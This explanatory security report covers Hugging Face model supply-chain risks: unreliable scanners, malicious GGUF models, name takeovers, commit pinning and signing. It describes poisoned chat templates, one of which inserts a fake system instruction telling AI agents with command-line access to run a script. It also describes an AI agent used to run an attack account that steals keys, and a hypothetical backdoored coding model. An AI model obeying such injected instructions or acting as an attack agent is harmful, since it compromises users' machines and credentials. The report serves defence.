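Kaggle's isolation helps people who run a model in one of its notebooks, but not those who download it. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub repositories rather than storing them, and runs the code that loads them. It doesn't check safety or integrity. A hub may scan files without documenting it, but then its users can't know what it looked for.

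### How reliable the labels are

Digregorio and colleagues also tested Hugging Face's scanners, with the hub's permission. They uploaded files that exploited the vulnerabilities they had found, along with harmless files for comparison. By then the vulnerabilities had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face's overall label is the most severe result from any scanner.

| Test files | Number | Overall label |
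|---|---|---|
| Malicious Keras models | 4 | 3 "Unsafe", 1 without a label because a scan never finished |
| Malicious Skops models | 2 | "Safe" |
| Malicious pickle file | 1 | "Unsafe" |
| Harmless Keras models with custom code | 2 | "Unsafe" |
| Harmless Keras models without custom code | 2 | "Safe" |

The Skops results are the most worrying. None of the scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face had introduced it as a safer alternative to pickle. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model", and together these produced the label "Safe". A user would reasonably take that label to mean that someone had examined the file. In a small survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners.

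A similar case, known as nullifAI, occurred earlier in 2025. ReversingLabs found malicious models whose pickle files were broken in a way that Picklescan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's pickle scan, couldn't handle. *Hugging Face*, a heise online news report on the case, described a screenshot showing that ClamAV and Protect AI had found no problem and that Picklescan hadn't recognised the file as a pickle. The models looked like a trial of the technique rather than an attack on real users.

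False alarms are much more common than malicious files. Of the 9,544 pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues found, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The other 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and used an ordinary Python function that an attacker could also use. The researchers also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a result. When they ran Picklescan on these two groups, it flagged about a quarter of the files it could scan (177 of 697).

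Scanners classify a file mainly by the functions named in it, but the same function can rebuild a network layer or help an attacker. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces what the file would do with each function and uses a language model to check whether this looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. They assembled the benchmark themselves, so DITTO may do worse against an attacker who has studied how it works.

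A scanner can also avoid false alarms by often giving no answer. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, sorted into 135 groups of known status. ModelScan made no mistakes on the 67 groups (49.6%) where it reached a verdict, but it failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. A company that accepts every file that raises no alert would run a serious risk of letting in malicious files if it used ModelScan. ModelAudit would be nearly unusable for a company that blocks every flagged file.

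### The Mir2k campaign and the Malspark scan

The attacks that came to light in November 2026 either didn't use pickle or didn't depend on it. Düzgün counted the hub's 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November during a scan for Malspark, a security project. Of these repositories, 226,310 contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running any.

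The Mir2k account accounted for two of the models and 1,946 of the downloads. It created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release, presumably so the account would be ready when they did. It uploaded its two "uncensored" language models on 22 and 24 November. Both already had the Windows program hidden after the weights, but their chat templates were harmless.

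On 26 November the account replaced the templates twice, the second time so that the attack would work on more people's computers. The model now began every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running the command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

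Loading the model didn't run the program, so a user who only chatted with it and ignored the strange command was safe. People who had downloaded the files before 26 November had the program on their disks but nothing that would prompt them to start it. Pinning the earlier commit would have kept both the harmless template and the hidden program.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models with no program inside. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün did not recover what the script would have fetched, so its purpose is unknown.

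Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in a GGUF file. One of Mir2k's programs had half a megabyte of filler after it, which defeats scanners that read only the end of a file. The other was compressed, which hides the patterns that antivirus programs look for. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists GGUF among the formats JFrog scans, but its scanner looks for code that runs while a model loads, and neither campaign used such code.

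Düzgün's scan covered public repositories on a single day, so it missed anything that Hugging Face had already taken down or that someone uploaded later. It looked for poisoned templates and for hidden data in GGUF files, but not for malicious Python files such as the loader that HiddenLayer found in the fake Privacy Filter repository in May. In laboratory tests, researchers have also hidden malware inside the weights themselves by making tiny changes to the numbers, and a check for extra bytes after the last tensor wouldn't find it.

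If the scan had taken place on 25 November, both Mir2k templates would have passed. The attached programs would still have been present, but only because the attacker had uploaded them in advance.

### The model with no weights

On 24 November, two days before the scan, JFrog reported on the malicious account run by an AI agent. The agent was ARTEX, an automated attack tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

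Its first model, the fake Llama, carried the same malicious code in bundled Python files and in two pickle files. Its chat template was also written to escape the restricted engine. According to ThreatRoundup, current default settings in PyTorch would have blocked the pickle files, and those in the transformers library would have blocked the template. The Python files would still have run for anyone who had enabled `trust_remote_code`.

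The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Its next model had no weights, so the pickle scanner had nothing to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code was written to steal keys from what looks like one particular system for running models and upload them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. That traffic would look normal to a company whose servers contact the hub all day.

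A check for missing weights might have caught this model, but it would also add to the false alarms, because some honest publishers upload only code or a tokenizer.

### What five in 3.27 million means

Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 650,000, which sounds reassuring. Other counts give very different rates.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced MalHug, a scanning system that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group used to monitor Hugging Face. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some opened a remote connection to the attacker or stole passwords. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned*.

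| Source | What it counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | Poisoned templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 1 in 650,000 |
| *Models Are Codes* | Models with malicious code | 1 in 7,700 |
| Protect AI | Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 1 in 27 |

Most of the gap comes from what each counted. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That policy is defensible for a scanner, but it makes the 51,700 a poor estimate of how many models are malicious. The 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues inspected suggest that the true number is far lower. Düzgün's figure undercounts, because it covers two fairly new tricks on one day and leaves out the older ones. For the hidden programs, a better denominator is the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which gives a rate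 of about one in 45,000.

The scan is decent evidence that these particular tricks were still rare in late November. But people don't pick repositories at random, so a user's risk may differ from one in 650,000. Many of the 3.27 million repositories probably get hardly any downloads, while attackers work hard to get theirs noticed. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on the trending list, where a single malicious repository can matter more than a thousand that nobody opens.

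### What a clean scan leaves open

Even a perfect scanner couldn't tell who made a model, because scanners examine only the files. If someone copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter byte for byte into an account with a misleading name, a scanner would have to give both repositories the same result. It also couldn't tell whether an attacker had replaced a publisher's weights with another model's, if the replacement was a valid file containing no code.

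A clean result also would not show how the model behaves. Someone could train a coding assistant to write insecure programs whenever a request mentions a certain bank. That training would change some of the numbers in the weights, but the file would still be an ordinary Safetensors file. Hugging Face's scanners look for malware, leaked keys and code that could run, and the file would contain none of these. For the same reason, most of the hub's "uncensored" models would presumably pass every scan. Protect AI does look for some backdoors that attackers build into a network's structure, but these differ from behaviour that a network has learned.

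Hugging Face tells users that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that they are responsible for checking files themselves. It also suggests loading models from people and organisations they trust, which requires knowing whose files they have.

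## How names and versions are fixed, and how they change

Most software requests a model by name alone, and the hub returns whichever files that name refers to at the time. The result can change from one day to the next because the publisher may have updated the model, moved it to another account or deleted it. A stranger can sometimes take over the name.

### From a name to files on disk

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) uses the example of an imaginary organisation called DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Suppose a clinic's server loads DentalAI/toothfAIry from Hugging Face, using code that identifies the model only by that name. The request goes through six steps.

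1. The software sends the name to the hub, which looks for an account called DentalAI with a model called toothfAIry.
2. If the owner has renamed or transferred the model, the hub redirects the request to the new address, and the software follows automatically.
3. The hub picks a branch. A branch is a named line of versions within a repository, and the default one is called main.
4. The hub looks up the newest commit on that branch, which has a 40-character hash.
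5. For each file in the commit, the hub returns the commit's hash, an identifier for the file's contents (the etag) and a download address, as Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows.
6. The software downloads the files and saves them in a cache, a folder on the clinic's server, so that it doesn't have to download them again next time.

Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the software saves each file under its etag. The etag is a SHA-1 digest for small files that Git stores directly and a SHA-256 digest, which uses a newer hash function, for large files. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the cache also records which commit the main branch last pointed to. If the user asks for the latest version and a file has changed, the software downloads the new file and keeps the old one beside it.

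Each of the first four steps can give a new result even if the clinic's code stays the same. A commit can't change, but the clinic's code doesn't specify which one to use.

A server will often load the new version when it restarts. If DentalAI publishes new weights on Monday and the clinic restarts one of its two servers on Tuesday, the servers will run different models under the same name, and neither will report an error. Hugging Face's download guide shows that the path of a cached file includes the commit hash, so an administrator can check which version each server has. But most people would only look there if they already suspected a problem.

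A model's old name can also redirect to a repository that different people control. *Repository Settings*, as it stood in March 2025, says that someone with admin rights in one Hugging Face organisation can transfer a model to another organisation where they have at least write rights. In *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, Wang worried that moving models to an organisation would break existing links, and was told that Hugging Face redirects them automatically. Someone whose code contains the old name may therefore not learn that a different organisation now controls the files.

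### Storage Buckets

A model repository keeps its history, so users can compare current files with earlier versions. Storage Buckets, which Hugging Face (2026) introduced on 10 March 2026 for intermediate training files, keep no history, and a new file overwrites the old one.

Deletion from a bucket is immediate and permanent, according to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*. If the clinic loaded weights from a bucket, it could still check them by recording each file's SHA-256 digest and comparing it after every download. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, but the bucket has no history showing what changed. The clinic also couldn't get the old version back unless it had kept a copy.

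Publishers can link a bucket from a model card, and the bucket then appears as a tag on the model's page. Readers might assume its files are part of the release. Pinning a commit of the model fixes the card's text, including the link, but the owner can still replace the files in the bucket.

Hugging Face recommends repositories for finished models. Moving a file there from a bucket currently means uploading it again, so the repository's history doesn't include earlier versions from the bucket.

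Histories in ordinary repositories aren't permanent either. Git keeps every past version, which takes up storage. Owners can free space by merging old commits into one or rewriting the history, which creates commits with new hashes. A user who pinned an old commit might then get an error, but wouldn't get a different file under the same hash.

### Taking over a deleted name

After an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload a model under an old model's full name. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this in a September 2025 study.

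If DentalAI deletes its account and models, requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry return a 404 ("not found") error. The clinic's server fails the next time it needs to download the model, and somebody will probably investigate. If an attacker registers the DentalAI name before anyone does, the server downloads the attacker's model and starts working again.

The outcome is different if another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and only then deletes the old account. Requests for the old name get a 307 redirect to Dentalligence/toothfAIry, so the clinic has no reason to update its code. If an attacker now registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, that model takes precedence over the redirect, and the clinic starts receiving the attacker's model without any interruption.

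I think... the transfer is more dangerous because nothing ever fails. Dentalligence could have prevented the attack by keeping the empty DentalAI account.

GitHub's ordinary redirects have the same weakness. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a renamed repository's old name, because the redirects would stop working. However, GitHub doesn't redirect requests for actions, the reusable components of build jobs. A job that uses an action from a renamed repository fails with the message "repository not found". This is inconvenient, but it makes users look up the new address.

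### The tests on Vertex AI and Azure

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models directly. On Google's Vertex AI, they looked for models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and found several that the service still offered with a green check mark. The mark means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI, but not who published it.

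They registered one of the available names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker enter commands. After Vertex AI deployed the model, they could get into the container it ran in, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. An attacker could have used these permissions to gain a foothold in a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the backdoors after both tests.

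They also searched GitHub for code that loads Hugging Face models by name, and checked whether the author names in those model names were available to register. Thousands of repositories, including some well-known projects, contained model names whose author name was available. One project used such a name as its default, so people who ran the program without choosing a model would have requested that one.

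Catalogues that take models from Hugging Face can spread the problem. Kaggle offered thousands of such models, and Saraf and Balassiano found that several had reusable names. A Kaggle user could therefore get an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for orphaned models (those whose author no longer exists) and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that Microsoft and Hugging Face also received warnings, but mentions no change at either company.

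Daily scans leave a gap of up to a day. They also have to catch a model while its author's name is unregistered, because once an attacker registers the name, a scan that checks only whether the author exists will find nothing wrong. Saraf and Balassiano don't describe Google's scan in enough detail to tell whether it has this weakness. They also describe no real attack of this kind, so the count of thousands of GitHub repositories measures only exposure.

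### Whether Hugging Face now reserves deleted names

Hugging Face could prevent these takeovers by never letting anyone else register a deleted name, but there is no clear public sign that it has adopted this rule. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed after they had discussed it with the companies. Hugging Face's changelog for June 2026 lists trusted publishing and service accounts but nothing about deleted names. This is weak evidence, because the changelog covers only about a month and Hugging Face could have made the change without announcing it. Until Hugging Face confirms such a rule, it is safer to assume that strangers can still register deleted names.

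Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply written on its behalf in the undated forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. A publisher who stops using an account is therefore safer leaving it in place than deleting it, provided that nobody can steal its password or tokens.

Reserving account names wouldn't fully protect Spaces, the small web applications on Hugging Face that often demonstrate a model and that other websites can embed. A Space's web address joins the account name and the application name with a hyphen, so acme-labs/demo and acme/labs-demo would have the same address. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) shows that after someone deletes a Space, an attacker can take over its address by creating another Space whose name leads to it, without needing the original account's name.

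About 47% of the 938,602 Spaces in the study had a hyphen in their identifier. The researchers observed 5,069 deletions over 30 days in April and May 2025 and found nine websites that still embedded a deleted Space whose address an attacker could take over. They regard nine as a lower bound.

### Pinning a commit

Engineers can close most of these gaps by pinning the model, which means setting `revision` to a commit's hash in the code that loads it. Suppose the clinic's engineer has tested commit 3f9c…a1 and pins the model to its full 40-character hash. The table compares what two servers receive if neither has the model in its cache.

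| What happens | Request by name only | Request for commit 3f9c…a1 |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI publishes an update | The new version | The tested version |
| DentalAI transfers the model to Dentalligence | Dentalligence's newest version | The tested version |
| DentalAI deletes its account and models | An error | An error |
| An attacker re-creates DentalAI/toothfAIry | The attacker's model | An error |

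After the attacker re-creates the model, the hub looks for 3f9c…a1 in the attacker's repository. The attacker's own commits have different hashes because their contents and history differ. An attacker who had kept a copy of DentalAI's repository could upload the old history unchanged. The hub would then find the commit, but it would contain DentalAI's original files.

The pin thus turns a silent replacement into an error, but somebody still has to handle the error correctly. The quickest way to get the server running again is to remove the pin or change it to the newest commit, and either would load the attacker's model.

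If the clinic already has the pinned commit in its cache, the software can load it without contacting the hub. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and checking the whole repository, then copying it to storage that the company controls. The company then no longer depends on the publisher to keep the model online.

### What SHA-1 means for a pin

Git normally computes commit hashes with SHA-1, which cryptographers have advised against for years. Whether this matters depends on who the attacker is.

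A stranger who wants to match DentalAI's existing hash would need about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, which is infeasible. But since 2017 researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 digest if they design both. A dishonest publisher could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful version of a small program file, publish the harmless one, then delete the repository and re-create it with the harmful one under the same commit hash. The risk is remote because current Git software detects the known methods and dishonest publishers have much easier options.

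The weights have stronger protection. Hugging Face's *Stop Abusing Git for ML Data* explains that a large file's pointer contains a SHA-256 digest, and the commit hash covers the pointer. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A publisher could instead try to make two pointers collide under SHA-1, but a pointer is a few lines of text in a fixed format, which leaves little room for the random-looking data the attack needs.

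Shortening a commit hash is a much bigger mistake than using SHA-1. Git often displays only the first seven characters, which have 16⁷ (about 268 million) possible values. An attacker can try that many variations of a commit on an ordinary computer.

Even when a user pins a version by its full hash, the user's software still relies on the hub to send the right files. A compromised hub could send different ones, and the software would detect this only if it recomputed the digests. The file names in the cache aren't evidence that it did, because they come from the etags the hub sent.

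### Files that a pin can miss

A pin applies to one repository. A model's configuration can make the loading software fetch Python code from a different repository, which has its own commits, so the hash that pins the weights does not pin that code. Loading software therefore accepts a separate pin for the code. If the engineer omits it, the code can change while the weights stay the same, and a server with `trust_remote_code` enabled will run the new code.

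Setting both pins hasn't always been enough. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM applied pins to some of a model's files but not to others. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reproduces the advisory, which lists several cases:

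- vLLM didn't pass on the code pin when it loaded code from another repository.
- It ignored the model pin when a user requested a single GGUF file directly.
- It loaded the image processor of Kimi-K2.5 without the pin.
- For BGE-M3, a model used in search, it loaded some additional weights without the pin.

According to the advisory, Kimi-Audio is the strongest example. vLLM loaded the model's main weights from the pinned commit, but it loaded the audio component's settings and weights from the same repository without a pin.

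The advisory does not claim that anyone exploited the flaw or that it can be used to bypass `trust_remote_code`. The flaw still matters to anyone who uses pins as records. An operator could have reviewed one commit, recorded it in the company's files and then unknowingly run a model assembled from two commits. Someone investigating an incident later would have examined the wrong weights.

A repository can also change during a single download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images and other media. The library checked the repository in one request and downloaded the files in a later one, so it could run unchecked code if the owner changed the repository in between. A pinned revision prevents this because both requests then use the same commit. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* records a flaw of this type, which Diffusers fixed in version 0.38.0.

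### Pinning a version that is already bad

Pinning a model to a commit preserves whatever that commit contains. Pinning both Mir2k models on 25 November 2026, the day before the account rewrote their chat templates, would have kept out the new templates but not the hidden program, which was there from the start. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the program's size as 11.47 MB.

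Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen points out that this didn't remove files people had already downloaded. For a company that had downloaded them, a record of the pinned commit is useful mainly for identifying which machines to check.

Pinning also blocks legitimate corrections. If DentalAI discovered that toothfAIry missed cavities in children's teeth and published better weights, the unpinned clinic would get them at its next restart, while the pinned clinic would keep using the old ones until someone changed the hash. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of bad habits in code that uses language models, therefore recommends combining pinning with change control, a procedure for reviewing and approving each update.

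### What version labels tell users

To decide whether to update, the clinic needs to know what has changed. Many software projects show this with semantic versioning, which uses numbers such as 2.4.1. Developers change the first number when the new version may break programs that depend on the old one, the second when they add features, and the third when they fix errors.

Hugging Face has no official version-numbering scheme for models, so publishers put version labels in the names. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) analysed 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. Some names, such as mixedbread-ai/mxbai-rerank-large-v1, are fairly clear, but a newcomer could hardly guess that in eachadea/ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, 7b is the model's size and 1.1 the version. One account had published two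 models with the same base and almost identical configurations under the names test_classifier and emotion_text_classifier.

More seriously, in 40.87% of cases where publishers changed weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change, so a user relying on them would have missed it.

Ajibode and colleagues also compared major versions, such as a step from v1 to v2, with minor ones, such as v1.0 to v1.1. Major versions averaged 31 changes and minor versions 10. But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions, and concluded that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. That may be slightly too harsh, since the averages suggest that a major version usually involves more changes. Still, the clinic can't tell from the version number whether its own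 software will keep working, which is the purpose of semantic version numbers.

Publishers seem to want better rules for names and versions. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software on GitHub. The publishers' three favourite improvements included a standard naming convention and compulsory semantic versioning. Users also wanted standard names, along with a compulsory model card template and disclosure of the models and data that a model depends on. Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted responded, so the answers may not be typical.

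The idea of requiring all versions of a model to be kept in one repository drew more resistance. Among publishers, 42% expected opposition to such a rule, compared with 26.3% of users. One publisher explained that separate repositories for each version are standard practice and serve different purposes.

Both arrangements have drawbacks for someone tracking versions. With a separate repository for each version, an unpinned request for toothfAIry-v1 won't return v2, but the user may never learn that v2 exists, and the publisher can still change the files in the v1 repository. With a single repository, every unpinned user moves to the new version automatically, whether or not their software is ready for it.

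Companies that offer models over the internet can likewise use either movable or fixed names. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* contrasts gpt-4o, which OpenAI can point to newer versions, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to one fixed version. The dated name is better for reproducing results, but customers never receive the model's weights, so they can't compute a digest and have to trust the provider to keep the version fixed.

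### How many projects pin their models

Very few of the projects researchers have examined pin everything. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 leading open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's Transformers library. They classed 1,618 of these (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and two as safe. The unsafe code was in 15,320 files.

They count a request as unsafe if it names a branch or a tag, or no revision at all. A tag is a label, such as v1.0.0, that a publisher attaches to a commit. The publisher can later move the tag to another commit, and so can an attacker who gets into the account. An engineer who writes `revision="v1.0.0"` therefore hasn't pinned the model, though they may well believe they have.

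The 97% probably overstates the danger to running systems. Some of the code is probably in tests and tutorials, and some projects load models that their own developers publish. The figure also covers only public code, so companies with strict internal rules may do better. Even so, only two of the 1,668 projects were safe, although the precaution takes just one extra setting per request.

Hinds and Kammel wrote *B615*, a check for Bandit, a free tool that looks for security problems in Python code. The check automatically flags downloads from Hugging Face that don't specify a commit hash, but it can't detect whether anyone examined the commit before pinning it.

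## What a cryptographic signature adds

A digest that comes from the same hub as the files gives no protection against someone who controls that hub.

### What outsiders could check after the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, intruders got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its own container images and software packages and found them clean.

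Hugging Face's statement about models is weaker than the one about its own software. That may be all the company could truthfully say about millions of repositories made by other people. Nothing suggests the statement about models was wrong, but most users had to rely on the company's word.

Users who had kept an earlier copy of a model could have checked for themselves whether its files had changed. Suppose the clinic that uses DentalAI/toothfAIry had downloaded the model in June. Its engineer could have downloaded the same commit again in late July and compared the SHA-256 digests of the two copies. If the digests matched, nobody had changed those files in between. But someone who first downloaded toothfAIry during the breach would have had no earlier copy to compare.

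Even the clinic's check couldn't show that the June copy was right. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point about ordinary software in *Signing is for the bad days*, writing that a recorded hash can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes".

DentalAI could list the digests on its own website, but users would have to look them up for every release. With a signature, users only need to learn DentalAI's key or identity once. They can then check every later release, including copies that come from another hub or a colleague.

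The protection a signature gives depends on who signs. Some software registries sign packages themselves after the upload. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), such a signature protects against a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. An intruder who controlled the registry's signing system could presumably sign altered files as well. To protect users against the hub itself, the publisher has to sign with something the hub doesn't control.

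### Signed commits

Because Git accepts any author name, Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that a publisher generates a key pair with GPG, a free encryption program, adds the public key to their Hugging Face account, and signs commits with the private key. The hub labels a signed commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it can't, and it gives unsigned commits no label.

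These labels are of little help after a breach of the hub, because they come from the hub. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. The researchers asked its engineers for access, but the engineers declined. The researchers searched public key servers too, but found few of the keys. An outsider can check a signed commit independently only if the publisher has made the key available elsewhere.

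Signed and unsigned commits can also appear in the same repository. Suppose a DentalAI engineer uploads the weights in a signed commit on Monday, and someone else changes the chat template in an unsigned commit on Tuesday. A user who downloads the model on Wednesday gets both, and Monday's commit still has its "Verified" label.

Schorlemmer and colleagues say that commit signatures guarantee only the changes in a commit. Technically, a signature on the newest commit covers every file, because the commit's hash does, but an engineer who signs a spelling correction in the model card has probably not checked the weights a colleague uploaded last month.

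### How many publishers signed

Very few publishers used commit signing, which Meiklejohn and colleagues found on under 2% of the models on the hub. The most detailed figures come from Schorlemmer and colleagues, who examined signatures from 2015 to 2023 on Hugging Face and three software registries. They included only packages with at least five versions, or five commits on Hugging Face, which left 128,338 models. For Maven Central, the main registry for Java software, they checked a random sample of 49,959 packages.

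| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid among those signed, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% of files | 68.5% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% of image versions | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% of files | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | None stated | 0.1% of commits | 20.2% |

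Of the 2.02 million Hugging Face commits from 2023, about 1,240 had signatures, and only 296 of these were valid.

Signatures usually fail for reasons other than forgery. On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the failures in 2023 involved the public key, which had often expired or was missing. The researchers also counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. On Hugging Face they could see only the hub's label, so they couldn't tell why signatures failed. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its tool doesn't let publishers upload them.

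The study also compared signing rates before and after particular events to see what makes publishers start signing. The rate on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the registry removed parts of its website that encouraged signing. The rate on Docker Hub rose after a September 2019 update that showed users more information about images. Attacks made no clear difference. Signing on Docker Hub hardly changed after a break-in there in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks ever, had no discernible effect either.

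These comparisons show correlation, and something else may have caused the rise on Docker Hub. Hugging Face had too few signatures to include in the tests. The evidence from Maven Central is more convincing, since a 97% signing rate is hard to explain without the rule that requires signing. But the rule didn't ensure that the signatures were good, since almost a third of them failed verification.

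Signing a first release also seems to be a barrier. Outside Maven Central, a package that already had one signed release was about 40 times as likely as usual to have another. Some of this may be because publishers who care about signing keep doing it.

No newer count seems to exist for Hugging Face, which now has almost six times as many model repositories as when the researchers collected their data. A new count would also need to include signatures on whole models, which a survey of commits misses.

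### Signing a whole model

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The model's publisher signs a list of all the files in the model, so one signature covers them all.

Suppose DentalAI wants to sign toothfAIry, which consists of four files.

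1. The signing tool computes a digest of each file. It can split very large files into chunks, hash each chunk and then hash the list of results.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list called a manifest:

```
chat_template.jinja    5b20…e7
config.json            c41d…09
model.safetensors      9ae7…3f
tokenizer.json         17f6…b2
```

3. It signs the manifest.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, usually called model.sig. DentalAI uploads this file with the model, whose own files stay the same.
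5. After downloading everything, the user runs a tool that computes the digests again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes model.sig as a Sigstore bundle, which contains an envelope and the public key or certificate. The envelope holds the signature and the manifest, which is a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for signed claims about software.

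Red Hat also demonstrates the process on IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The check succeeds after the model is signed, then fails with the message "Signature mismatch" after Red Hat deletes config.json.

A signed manifest prevents an attacker from combining the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. If each file were signed separately, every signature in that combination would still be valid, even though DentalAI had never released it.

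The manifest also has to include small files such as the chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign only the weights and notes that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release.

Suppose an intruder at the hub wants to give toothfAIry a new chat template. The result depends on what else the intruder changes.

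| What the intruder does | What the user's check finds |
|---|---|
| Replaces the template only | The template's digest doesn't match the manifest |
| Also edits the manifest | The signature doesn't match the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with another identity | The signature is valid, but it isn't DentalAI's |
| Deletes model.sig | There is no signature to check |

In the last two cases, users notice the attack only if they know what to expect. A missing signature isn't suspicious by itself, because most models don't have one.

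### Certificates that last ten minutes

Publishers can sign in the OMS format with an ordinary key or a company certificate. Both require them to keep a private key safe for years, and the figures from Maven Central and PyPI suggest that people are bad at managing keys. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the signing tool, recommends Sigstore instead. Sigstore is an open-source project that lets publishers sign without keeping a key.

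Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the process, which would work like this for DentalAI:

1. A release engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives an identity token. An automated build job can get one too, as it does for trusted publishing.
2. The engineer's computer generates a new key pair.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate. This links the public key to an identity, for example release@dentalai.example, and is valid for about 10 minutes.
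4. The computer signs the manifest.
5. It sends the signing details and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor adds them as a new entry and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The computer deletes the private key.

A thief who breaks into DentalAI a week later won't find a signing key to steal. The certificate will have expired before most users download the model, but they can still verify the signature, using the log entry or a separate signed timestamp as evidence that DentalAI signed while the certificate was valid.

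### The transparency log

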